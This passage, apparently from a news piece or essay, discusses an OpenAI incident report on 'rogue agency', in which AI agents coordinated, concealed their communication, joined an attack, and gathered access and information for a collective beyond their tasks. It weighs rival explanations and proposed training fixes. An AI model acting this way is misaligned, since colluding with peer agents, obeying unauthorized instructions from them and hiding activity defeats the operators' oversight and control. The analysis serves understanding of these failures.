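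OpenAI also calls the incident a warning shot, but its technical report describes an "outlier scenario" that arose from a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from peers. Critics say this description makes the problem sound more ordinary than it is. Others doubt that "rogue agency" is the right term. One reader of Cotra's essay suggested that the system was simply trying very hard to complete its task, and that communication and concealment were useful for doing so.

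This simpler explanation fits most of the reasons that agents gave for joining the attack. It explains less well why some agents took risks for others and expected nothing in return, or why, as OpenAI found, some had stopped reasoning about their own tasks and were gathering access and information for the collective. OpenAI now plans to train its models to stop safely when a task is impossible and to distrust unauthorized instructions from other agents. Testing each change on its own could help decide between the explanations. If persistence on hopeless tasks was the main cause, teaching agents to stop should prevent most of the organizing. If agents also adopt the aims of a group they meet, some would still join a board that others had started, even when they could solve their own tasks.
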